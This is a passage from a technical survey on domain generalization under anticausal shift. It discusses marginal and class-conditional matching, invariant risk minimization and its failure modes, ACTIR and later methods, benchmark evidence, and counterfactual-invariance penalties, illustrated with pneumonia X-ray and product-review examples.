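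In anticausal data, marginal matching removes the features that a doctor would want to keep. For example, suppose a sign of pneumonia appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people at every hospital. It appears in 38% of all patients at hospital A and 56% at hospital B, only because more of B's patients are ill. A marginal penalty penalizes this difference, which pushes the network to discard the sign.

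Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in three collections of digit images whose class frequencies differ. They trained an adversarial network on labelled images from one collection and unlabelled images from another. In all four pairings they tried, accuracy on the second collection rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the first kept rising. They saw similar curves on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. The decline fits the theory, but the collections also differ in style, and the theorem doesn't predict when matching starts to hurt accuracy.

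### The same distribution within each class

Class-conditional matching compares sick patients only with sick patients and healthy patients only with healthy ones, so it requires φ(X) ⊥ D | Y. The sign of pneumonia meets this condition at any prevalence, because it appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both hospitals. A perfect classifier also meets it, although marginal matching would rule that classifier out. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine marginal matching with a low training error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. It proposes generalized label shift instead, which requires the learned representation, but not necessarily the raw input, to have the same distribution within each class across domains.

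Class-conditional matching needs labels from every domain it matches. A researcher with labelled images from several hospitals can use it to train a model for a new one. If the new hospital's images are to be matched too but have no labels, the researcher has to estimate its class frequencies, for example with the method based on error rates. The researcher can then reweight the old data to those frequencies before comparing the features, but errors in the estimate carry over into the representation.

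Matching within classes also removes traces of V only if the association between V and Y differs between the training domains. Suppose women make up 90% of the sick in one hospital and 70% in another. A feature that reveals sex then has a different distribution among the sick in the two hospitals, and the penalty discourages its use. If women make up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both hospitals, the feature has the same distribution within each class, so the penalty does not discourage its use. A model that relies on the feature would then do worse in a third hospital where the association is reversed, and this problem could not be detected from the training data.

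### Only the causes of the label

Another approach starts from the independence of mechanisms. If P(Y | causes of Y) is a fixed mechanism, a predictor that uses only the causes should keep working when everything else changes. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction, which searches for a set of features whose relationship with Y is the same in every domain. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the method regresses Y on each candidate set within each domain and checks whether the residuals, the differences between the predictions and the true values, have the same distribution in every domain.

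An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why effects of the label can mislead. A feature X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²,
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The variance σ² is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on both features gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), so the weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. X₂, the effect of Y, is the better predictor in training because it differs from Y by only a little noise. But if the process that produces X₂ fails in a new domain, the regression on both features can be wrong by any amount, while the regression on X₁ is unaffected.

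Invariant causal prediction itself has trouble with this example, because the noise in Y and the residuals both differ between the domains. The number of candidate sets also doubles with each additional feature, and the method needs features that could meaningfully be causes, which single pixels are not.

Purely anticausal data present a more basic problem. None of the features causes Y, so no features are usable and the only prediction left is the average of Y. In the pneumonia example, every patient would get the same score, and that score would be wrong if the prevalence changed.

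The rule against predicting Y from its effects follows from how much change its proponents want a predictor to handle. Arjovsky and colleagues consider every intervention that leaves the average of Y given its causes unchanged and keeps Y's noise within limits. Some of these interventions stop the disease from producing its usual signs, so no symptom is reliable under all of them. But if the disease produces the same signs in every hospital, there is no reason to ignore them.

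### The same best classifier in every domain

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, doesn't require anyone to identify the causes. It looks for a representation φ(X) for which one classifier w is the best choice in all domains at once. Writing R^e for the expected loss in domain e, the objective is

minimize over φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w∘φ),
subject to: w minimizes R^e(w̄∘φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training domain e.

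For a yes-or-no label and the usual losses, the best classifier outputs P(Y=1 | φ(X)). The constraint therefore requires the probability of disease given φ(X) to be the same in every domain, which is the condition Y ⊥ D | φ(X).

Solving this directly is hard, because each attempt at φ requires finding the best classifier in every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, lets φ(X) output the prediction itself and multiplies it by a single number w, fixed at 1:

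minimize over φ: Σ_e [ R^e(φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w·φ) at w = 1‖² ].

The gradient in the penalty is the rate at which the loss in domain e would change if all predictions became slightly stronger or weaker. If it is zero in every domain, this rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

Whether X* satisfies the IRM constraint depends on the class frequencies. By Bayes' rule,

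odds of disease given X* = [ P(X*|Y=1) / P(X*|Y=0) ] × [ P(Y=1) / P(Y=0) ].

In anticausal data the first factor is the same in every domain, so X* passes if the second factor, the prevalence, is also the same and fails if it varies. The sign that appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4. A patient who shows it has a 63% probability of pneumonia at a prevalence of 30%, and an 86% probability at a prevalence of 60%. No single classifier is best in both hospitals unless the signs it uses identify the disease with certainty.

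Researchers can avoid this problem by reweighting the labelled training domains so that they all have the same class frequencies. They then have to apply the usual correction to the scores for the prevalence in the new hospital. The table shows how X* performs without this reweighting.

| Requirement | X* when P(Y) is the same in all domains | X* when P(Y) varies |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal matching: φ(X) ⊥ D | Passes | Fails |
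| Class-conditional matching: φ(X) ⊥ D given Y | Passes | Passes |
| Only causes of Y | Fails | Fails |
| Invariant risk minimization: Y ⊥ D given φ(X) | Passes | Fails |

### Colored MNIST and the failures of the penalty

The standard test for IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits. They label digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip a random 25% of the labels. They then colour each image red or green so that colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. A model that relies on colour does well in training but is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain, while a model that relies on shape is right 75% of the time in all three domains.

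In Colored MNIST, colour is an effect of the label, so it acts as a shortcut. Shape is, strictly speaking, a cause, because the label comes from the digit. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to generate the same data, in which the label comes first and produces both shape and colour. Success on Colored MNIST therefore can't show that a method depends on causes. IRM can succeed in the anticausal version because the classes are equally common in every domain.

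Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two binary features, shape and colour, and solved it exactly. With the original numbers, the exact IRM objective and its simplified form both select shape. They then made shape the stronger cue, so that it agreed with the label 90% of the time, while colour agreed 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. The table gives the squared losses, including in a test domain where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. "Simplified IRM" is IRMv1 with an extremely large λ.

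| Predictor | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Simplified IRM does worse in the test domain than training with no invariance penalty, because its constraint excludes only predictors that a uniform rescaling would improve. With labels coded as −1 and 1, one of the remaining predictors outputs 0.96 when both cues point to class 1 and 0.29 when only shape does. Rescaling wouldn't improve it in any domain, however strong or weak the colour cue is. This predictor uses colour, but the optimization selects it because it has a lower training loss than a predictor that uses only shape. Adding training domains doesn't help unless colour disagrees with the label in at least 29%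 of cases on average. Raising λ makes the predictor depend more on colour.

Trained networks showed a milder version of this. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training, but with the changed numbers, the two performed about the same.

Limited data cause another problem. Kamath and colleagues took three training domains from which simplified IRM learns the right predictor, then altered the rates slightly to imitate sampling error, for example from 0.25 to 0.245. After that, only the predictor that always outputs zero met the constraint exactly. A softer penalty can tolerate such noise, but nobody had a principled way to choose its weight. Arjovsky and colleagues had picked their IRMv1 network partly by its accuracy on the test domain and had set the options for ordinary training arbitrarily, which gave IRMv1 a considerable advantage.

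Rosenfeld and colleagues reported a different failure in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). According to a summary by Kamath and colleagues, the paper constructs a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRMv1 objective and behaves almost like the invariant one on the training domains, but does no better than ordinary training in domains far from them. The construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, so the network can recognize which domain an input comes from and behave invariantly only in the training domains. This might also be possible with X-rays from hospitals whose scanners produce visibly different images.

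*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another coloured version of MNIST, in which the label has no causes. Each label had two colours, mixed 60:40 in one training domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a model given the images in grey worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colours, colour identified the label with certainty in every training domain, so the IRM constraint did not discourage relying on it.

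### ACTIR: fewer kinds of change, more usable features

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, began with the problem that anticausal data contain no causes to use. Their answer was to narrow the range of changes that a predictor has to survive. In their graph, a hidden common cause U influences both Y and V, and Y and V both influence X. Only the distribution of U may change between domains:

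P^e(X, Y, V) = Σ_u P(X, Y, V | U=u) · Q^e(u).

Everything else stays fixed, including how the disease and the patient's sex affect the image. This rules out the drastic interventions under which no symptom is reliable. Because fewer changes are allowed, more predictors count as invariant, including some that use effects of the label.

The method, called ACTIR, doesn't require anyone to record V or even to know what it is. It learns a stable part g(X), which should depend only on X*, and an unstable part h(X), which should depend only on the features that V affects. The prediction for domain e, as log-odds, is

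f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X),

where M^e is a set of weights specific to the domain. This has the same form as the calculation for the ambiguous film, with g supplying the evidence from the signs of pneumonia and M^e h supplying the adjustment for sex. In a hospital with no labelled cases, one uses g alone. A few labelled cases are enough to estimate M^e, because h is already known.

Since V is unrecorded, the algorithm needs some other way to tell the two parts apart. In the graph, Y blocks every path between X* and the features that V affects, provided that X* doesn't itself influence those features. In an animal photograph, for instance, it should be possible to change the animal without changing the background. If g and h really depend on separate parts, then g(X) ⊥ h(X) | Y, which labelled data can test. The converse doesn't hold, so a pair g and h may pass without having separated the two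 parts correctly. Jiang and Veitch also enforce only a weaker condition,

E[ g · (h − E[h|Y]) ] = 0,

which says that g and h have no linear association within classes, on average over the classes.

In training, a shared network Φ produces all the features. A fixed map W^b selects the ones that form g, and a map W^e for each domain adds the adjustment. The outer problem chooses Φ to minimize

Σ_e [ γ · R^e((W^b + W^e)Φ) + (1 − γ) · R^e(W^bΦ) ],

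so that the predictions are accurate both with the adjustment and without it. The inner problem chooses each W^e to minimize the loss in its own domain plus a penalty for breaking the condition on g and h. As in IRMv1, a penalty on the gradient replaces the exact solution of the inner problem.

Jiang and Veitch compared ACTIR with ordinary training, IRM and MAML, a method that trains networks to adapt quickly. Their synthetic data had a stable feature that agreed with the label 75% of the time and an unstable one that agreed 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains but 10% in the test domain. In their Colored MNIST, colour agreed with the label at the same rates as the unstable feature. The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test domain.

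| Method | Synthetic | Synthetic, after 10 labels | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, after 10 labels | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0 | 11.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 70.8 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 74.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 71.6 |
| MAML | 17.1 | 44.0 | 22.2 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| ACTIR | 74.8 | 89.3 | 70.3 | 85.3 | 77.7 |

IRM also finds the stable feature in the synthetic data, as expected when the classes are equally common in every domain. ACTIR's clearest advantage is in adaptation. When the unstable feature's relationship with the label reverses, the best possible accuracy is 90%, and ACTIR almost reaches it after adapting to ten labelled cases. The Colored MNIST scores benefited partly from how the settings were chosen, because the validation domain already had colour reversed, agreeing with the label only 20% of the time. A researcher with only the two training domains could not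 have chosen settings this way.

The differences are smaller on photographs and drawings. PACS contains images in four styles, and each test trains a model on three styles and evaluates it on the fourth. ACTIR was the most accurate method on art, cartoons and photographs, but the least accurate on sketches, at 62.1% compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the three colour styles were too similar to prepare a model for sketches, which have no colour.

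They had balanced the classes in PACS because their guarantee requires it. If P(Y) is the same in every domain, then among predictors that V cannot influence, the best one in one domain is also the best in the others. But U influences Y, so a change in the distribution of U will usually change P(Y) too. On VLCS, four photograph collections whose class frequencies differ, ACTIR beat ordinary training by 2.4 and 1.5 percentage points on two collections and roughly tied on the other two.

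ACTIR can also reduce accuracy when its assumptions are wrong. Jiang and Veitch built an example in which the stable feature causes the label and also influences the unstable feature. In that example, ACTIR's accuracy fell to 43.5%, compared with 69.6% for IRM.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, returned to class-conditional matching with ACIA, a method that learns two layers of features. The lower layer keeps the influences of both the label and the domain, and the upper layer is meant to keep only the label's influence. A penalty compares the average upper-layer features between domains within each class. Unlike the MMD, it compares only averages, so it doesn't detect other differences between the distributions.

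ACIA reached 84.4% on Camelyon17, while the best method it was compared with reached 65.5%. The 19-point gap overstates the progress, because Jiang and Veitch had already reported 70.8% for ordinary training and 77.7% for ACTIR, though in a different experimental set-up. Behnam and Wang's 99% on coloured MNIST must come from an easier version of the task, because with the original label noise, even a model that made the best possible use of both shape and colour could not exceed 90%.

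Their next method, SaCRL, chooses the requirement from the data. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026), the candidates are φ(X) ⊥ D | Y for anticausal data and Y ⊥ D | φ(X) and φ(X) ⊥ D for two kinds of causal data with hidden confounders. A kernel measure of dependence measures how badly φ(X) violates each requirement. Training mainly penalizes the smallest violation, on the theory that only the right requirement is compatible with accurate predictions. On synthetic anticausal data, SaCRL identified the structure in 68% of runs with 500 examples and 95% with 5,000.

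On Colored MNIST, SaCRL achieved 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training, 21.3% for IRM, and 10.3% for CIRCE, which enforces the anticausal condition directly. SaCRL's score was the highest, but it was below the 50% or so expected from random guessing and the 75% that shape alone gives. SaCRL selected the anticausal condition in 92% of runs. Shape satisfies all three conditions on this task because the classes are equally common in both domains, so the selection must depend on something else about the learned features, such as how much colour they still contain.

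SaCRL also had the best averages on three image benchmarks, beating ordinary training by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. In these tests, Behnam and Wang kept most of the network frozen and chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test domain. When they trained the whole network on PACS with photographs held out, the advantage disappeared, with SaCRL scoring 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The structure selected on PACS was anticausal when the held-out style was art or sketches, and causal when it was photographs or cartoons. The training sets overlap heavily, and leaving out one style is unlikely to reverse the relationship between pictures and labels. None of the three conditions held exactly in any of these tests.

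### Benchmarks and the case for using every feature

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They gave each method they tested comparable tuning and found that none, including causal methods such as IRM, consistently outperformed ordinary training.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the features themselves on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's features using published research and expert advice. They classified a feature as causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A larger set of "arguably causal" features adds those that only plausibly influence the outcome and those where the influence may run both ways. Five tasks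 also had features that are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

One task is to predict whether a person has diabetes, with domains defined by race. Education and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, although insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease count as anticausal.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, about 42,000 in all, and selected them by accuracy in the training domains. Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new domains in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. Accuracy also fell significantly less in the new domain with all features in seven tasks. It fell less with causal features only for hospital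 mortality, where those models again predicted the more common outcome.

Used alone, anticausal features were no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This is what one would expect if effects of the label carry useful information that remains partly valid in the new domain, and it counts against discarding them on principle.

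IRM and four related methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where they could be run. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task to see whether their sorting of the features had mattered, and almost none significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions came from the task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tests, which is surely a cause of the answer.

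*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the causal features had an unstable relationship with the outcome, while some of the other features had a stable one. On this view, the experiments show that the causal theory's assumptions fail on these datasets, and don't test whether causal features transfer better when the assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, and say that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. But the objection also weakens the case for the causal approach, because knowing which features are causes adds little if researchers must first check which ones are stable.

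Nastl and Hardt offer one explanation for why using all the features works well. They argue that if each domain is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. The hospital where the association between sex and pneumonia is reversed is a reweighted version of the training data, yet for each sex, the best diagnosis for the ambiguous film there is the opposite of the best one in the training data.

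As with the ambiguous film, a shortcut still helps if its association with the label weakens only moderately, so a benchmark with mild shifts will favour models that use it. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) therefore require that the spurious correlation reverse or become weak enough in the new domain for a test to be useful. In benchmarks where it reverses, they found no strong positive correlation between models' accuracy in the old and new domains. If a benchmark doesn't meet this condition, a high score for ordinary training is little evidence of how the same model would do in a hospital where the association had reversed.

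## Counterfactual invariance and the choice of penalty (2021)

Researchers can check whether a model depends on a shortcut by testing it in several domains. They can also run a stress test, which means changing something in the input that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the prediction changes. Suppose a model predicts star ratings from film reviews. If replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating, the model is using the film's genre. Veitch and colleagues worked out what conditions a model must meet to pass such tests, and how to train one without the altered texts.

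### Passing a stress test

Let X(v) be the text as it would have been if V had taken the value v and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to V if

f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for all values v and v′.

Researchers observe only one version of each text, so they can't check counterfactual invariance directly. A stress test approximates the check by editing the text, for example by swapping an actor's name in a film review. That swap leaves the plot and the jokes unchanged, whereas a review of the same film remade as a romance would differ in many other ways.

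Veitch and colleagues divide X into three parts:

- X*, which V does not affect.
- X_V, which V affects and which has no direct causal link with Y. These features are the shortcuts.
- X_YV, a mixed part that V affects and that is also causally linked to Y.

In anticausal data, Y influences X* and the mixed part, while in causal data those two parts influence Y. Sandler's name belongs to the mixed part if he tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, because the name then depends on both genre and quality. Nobody has to specify which words belong to each part. Veitch and colleagues prove that when V is discrete, as genre is, a predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if it is a function of X* alone.

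### From the graph to an independence condition

Although X* is hidden, the causal graph shows how it relates to V, and any function of X* relates to V in the same way. This gives a condition that researchers can check on ordinary data in which V is recorded.

In anticausal data, X* and V are independent given Y, as in the pneumonia graph. A counterfactually invariant predictor must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ V | Y, which is separation. This is true whether the association between Y and V comes from a common cause or from selection.

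In causal data with a common cause, the condition is different. Take the task of predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful, where V is the sentiment of the review. If book reviews tend to be more positive, and people who buy books are also readier to vote reviews helpful, the product type is a common cause:

X* → Y ← product type → V.

Y is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on Y. A counterfactually invariant predictor must therefore satisfy independence, f(X) ⊥ V, and will usually violate separation.

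Suppose, for example, that half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment. Readers find 90% of detailed book reviews helpful and 50% of short ones, compared with 60% and 20% for clothing. For simplicity, suppose also that all the book reviews are positive and all the clothing reviews negative. The predictions of a model that uses only the level of detail then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. Among the helpful reviews, however, 64% of the positive ones are detailed and 75% of the negative ones, because clothing reviews are less likely to be helpful overall and the same 40-point increase from detail is proportionally larger for them. A penalty for violating separation would therefore discourage the model from using detail, which is the feature it should use.

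The third case is causal data with selection and no common cause. If a review's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Y and V, the path is

X* → Y → inclusion ← V.

Looking only at included reviews opens this path, and conditioning on Y blocks it. But conditioning on Y also opens a path through the mixed part, X* → Y ← X_YV ← V. The theorem therefore assumes that the association is purely spurious, meaning that the mixed part adds no information about Y once X* and V are known. Under that assumption, the predictor must satisfy separation, as in anticausal data. If causal data have both a common cause and selection, the theorem gives neither condition.

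### Two penalties and what the wrong one does

Veitch and colleagues enforce independence with the marginal MMD penalty and separation with the conditional one, each weighted by λ. Unlike class-conditional matching of domains, this method needs data from only one domain, but the data must include V or a good proxy for it.

The pneumonia data show what can go wrong when a researcher applies the marginal penalty to anticausal data. A predictor based on X* gave women higher average scores than men, because more of the women were ill. As in the marginal matching of domains, the penalty can push a network to ignore the signs of disease. But a network can also reduce the gap by detecting the patient's sex and lowering the women's scores, which makes its predictions depend on V by design. (Reweighting the data first, so that Y and V are independent, avoids the problem.)

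### Experiments with BERT

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning the language model BERT with each penalty at many values of λ.

Their first dataset was the opening words of Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The label Y was whether the review gave four or five stars. They drew V at random for each review and marked its value by adding a suffix to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". Swapping the suffixes gave exact counterfactuals. They resampled the reviews so that Y and V agreed in only 30% of cases.

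With the conditional penalty, the share of predicted labels that flipped after the swap fell to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties that made the model pass the stress test also made it very inaccurate. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because, in this dataset, 30% of the reviews with one suffix are positive, compared with 70% of those with the other. Under Zhao and Gordon's bound, a predictor that satisfies independence must therefore misclassify at least 20% of the reviews, however clear they are.

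Veitch and colleagues class this dataset as anticausal because reviewers write the text to explain their score. But the work on Yelp reviews showed that many reviewers may write first and rate afterwards. This matters little here, because the association comes from selection and is purely spurious, so the theorem requires the conditional penalty whichever causal direction is right. The experiment therefore can't show that causal direction made the difference.

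The next experiments used natural wording, with star ratings as a proxy for the sentiment V. In the anticausal task, the label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, since the type of product shapes the review. In the causal task, the label was whether the review had received many helpful votes. The stress test swapped positive and negative adjectives.

In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the anticausal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than training without a penalty did. Veitch and colleagues don't explain this result, but it is what one would expect if the network used sentiment to even out the two groups' scores.

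They also varied how often Y and V agreed in the test data. In the training data, the two agreed 30% of the time. As agreement rose, models trained without a penalty became much less accurate, and in the causal task they did worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with the matching penalty performed best in the new domains but were somewhat less accurate in the original one.

These two tasks differ in how the association arose as well as in causal direction. Veitch and colleagues created the association in the anticausal task by selecting reviews. In the causal task, they counted a review as helpful if its votes exceeded a threshold that depended on its sentiment, which imitates a common cause. Under the theorem, causal data with selection would have needed the conditional penalty. The results support matching the penalty to the whole process that produced the data, and a researcher who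 knows only the causal direction may still choose the wrong penalty.

The last experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators gave annotators a first sentence and a label and asked them to write a second sentence to fit, which makes the task anticausal. Annotators often wrote contradictions by adding a word such as "not", so negation words predict the label. Veitch and colleagues took V to be the presence of such a word and measured accuracy in the worst of the six groups formed by Y and V. The conditional penalty greatly improved this accuracy, with only a small loss in overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve it. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and accuracy in the worst group fell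 to zero.

### Which features should a model ignore?

MNLI is an odd test of counterfactual invariance, because negation often changes the correct answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" followed by "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the second sentence no longer contradicts the first.

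Joshi and colleagues describe features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another value replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the current one. Both probabilities are low for the name of a film's director, so a sentiment model should ignore it. Negation has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, so a model needs it but shouldn't rely on it alone. They found that removing such features from a model's representation significantly reduced its accuracy.

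The conditional penalty can still be useful on MNLI, because separation is a weaker requirement than counterfactual invariance. A model that labelled every pair correctly would satisfy separation, since its prediction would always equal Y, but it would fail counterfactual invariance, since its answer would change when removing "not" changed the correct label. The improvement in the worst group is therefore evidence that the penalty helps, but it doesn't show that the model became invariant to negation or that it should have.

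Features like negation also complicate stress tests. To test whether a model relies too heavily on such a feature, researchers have to keep the feature and change its context, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues examined sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large, a larger model of the same kind as BERT, correctly classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI but only 56.2% of those in a specially written challenge set. The challenge set also required understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so shared words alone can't explain the low score.

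Another option is to rewrite the text so that the label stays the same. *UNMASK* (2026) does this automatically for MNLI. In one original pair, one sentence says that Hindu and Buddhist temples may both take the pagoda form, and the other contradicts it, beginning "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples". The rewrite removed the negation and three related patterns but kept the contradiction. A model that changed its answer after the rewrite would be relying on the wording.

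We can't tell from correlations in the data which features belong in V. Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed treating every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious, arguing that context can always reverse a word's meaning. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to distinguish words that are uninformative about the label from words that have no effect on it. Suppose 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" is then informative, although replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged.

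A feature can also affect the label without predicting it by itself. Suppose positive sentences are split equally between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that predict the label even though changing them would not alter it. Identifying them takes knowledge of the subject, because correlations alone can't show whether changing a feature would change the label.

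### Guarantees in new domains

Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for domains that share a causal graph and P(Y) and may differ only in the distribution of the common cause or the rule for selecting cases. Under the right assumptions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest loss of any such predictor in the new domain. The result covers squared error and logarithmic loss.

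The proof for anticausal data is short and needs fewer assumptions than the proof for causal data. The best function of X* is the probability of the label given X*, which by Bayes' rule depends only on P(X*|Y) and P(Y). The graph implies that P(X*|Y) stays fixed, and P(Y) is fixed by assumption. If P(Y) does change, one can apply the correction for label shift to the scores.

| Data | Matching penalty | Further assumptions for the guarantee |
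|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Conditional | None |
| Causal, with selection only | Conditional | The association is purely spurious |
| Causal, with a common cause only | Marginal | The association is purely spurious, and X* and the common cause contribute separately to Y |

In the helpful-reviews example, detail raises the share of helpful votes by 40 percentage points for both books and clothing, so detail and product type contribute separately. If detail helped book reviews but put off clothing shoppers, the best prediction from detail would depend on the mix of products, so no predictor based on detail alone would be best in every domain.

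The guarantee compares invariant predictors only with one another, so a predictor that isn't invariant may do better everywhere. For example, the only useful feature of an X-ray might be a sign that appears only in women with pneumonia. A counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore the sign, because the sign would disappear if the patient were a man, and so it gives everyone the same score. But in every hospital, anyone with the sign has pneumonia, so a predictor that used it would always have a lower loss.

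Veitch and colleagues rule out such cases with two conditions. The association must be purely spurious, and the data must overlap, meaning that every value of V occurs with at least two different labels. Of all predictors, the best invariant one then has the lowest loss in its worst domain. A predictor that lowers its loss by using V does so on certain combinations of V and Y, and there is a domain where the same values of V come with other labels, which raises its loss. This protection can reduce accuracy in domains where the association weakens only a little, as in the ambiguous film example.

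The theory also assumes that X* and V have no common cause of their own. If women in one hospital came in later than men, with more advanced pneumonia, the signs of disease would differ between sick women and sick men. The conditional penalty would then push the network to discard useful evidence.

### The gap between independence and invariance

A predictor can satisfy the right independence condition without being counterfactually invariant, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge, because the condition applies to whole groups while invariance must hold in each individual case. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved that no set of independence conditions puts any limit on how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if V changed.

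For example, suppose technicians place a marker on the left or right of each X-ray at random. A program diagnoses pneumonia in women whose marker is on the left and in men whose marker is on the right. It flags half of the women and half of the men, among both the sick and the healthy, so it satisfies both independence and separation. But if any patient's sex were different, the diagnosis would be too. Training for accuracy would steer a network away from this program, because its diagnoses are unrelated to whether patients have pneumonia. Less extreme versions are harder to rule out, so a model that does well on an independence test still needs a stress test.

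Fawkes and Evans also showed that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variables affected by V. If V affects every variable, the only invariant predictor is a constant. The assumption that X* can be recovered from the features is therefore a strong one.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, gave a sufficient condition for a weaker definition of counterfactual invariance, under stronger assumptions. Their definition compares the distributions of predictions under different values of V, given what is known about a case. They assume that the causal graph is known and that the data include the variables needed to block non-causal paths. They also assume, though it can't be tested, that each observed case is compatible with only one value of the unobserved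 noise.

In simulated anticausal data with an unobserved common cause, which violates their assumptions, their method and the one from 2021 performed about equally. They measured how much a prediction varied, on average, when they changed V. Doubling the penalty weight lowered this variance from 1.69 to 1.48 with their method and raised it from 1.71 to 1.88 with the earlier one. Both changes are close to the variation between runs. Neither method may have achieved much because the simulated feature was the sum of Y, V and noise, so it had no separate part unaffected by V.

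### Labels and attributes that are continuous

Comparing groups within each class is practical when there are two or three classes. It becomes difficult when Y is continuous, such as a camera angle, because hardly any two cases share the same value. Neural networks also learn from small batches, so each training step provides very little data for the comparison.

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, addressed this with a penalty called CIRCE. It relies on a result from 1980, by which a representation φ(X) is independent of V given Y exactly when

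E[ g(φ(X)) · ( h(V,Y) − E[h(V,Y) | Y] ) ] = 0

for all functions g and h whose squares have finite averages. Suppose the task is to estimate the camera angle Y from a photograph of a face, and V is the direction of the light. The bracket measures how the lighting in one photograph differs from what is usual at that camera angle. If the condition holds, nothing in the representation is correlated with this difference.

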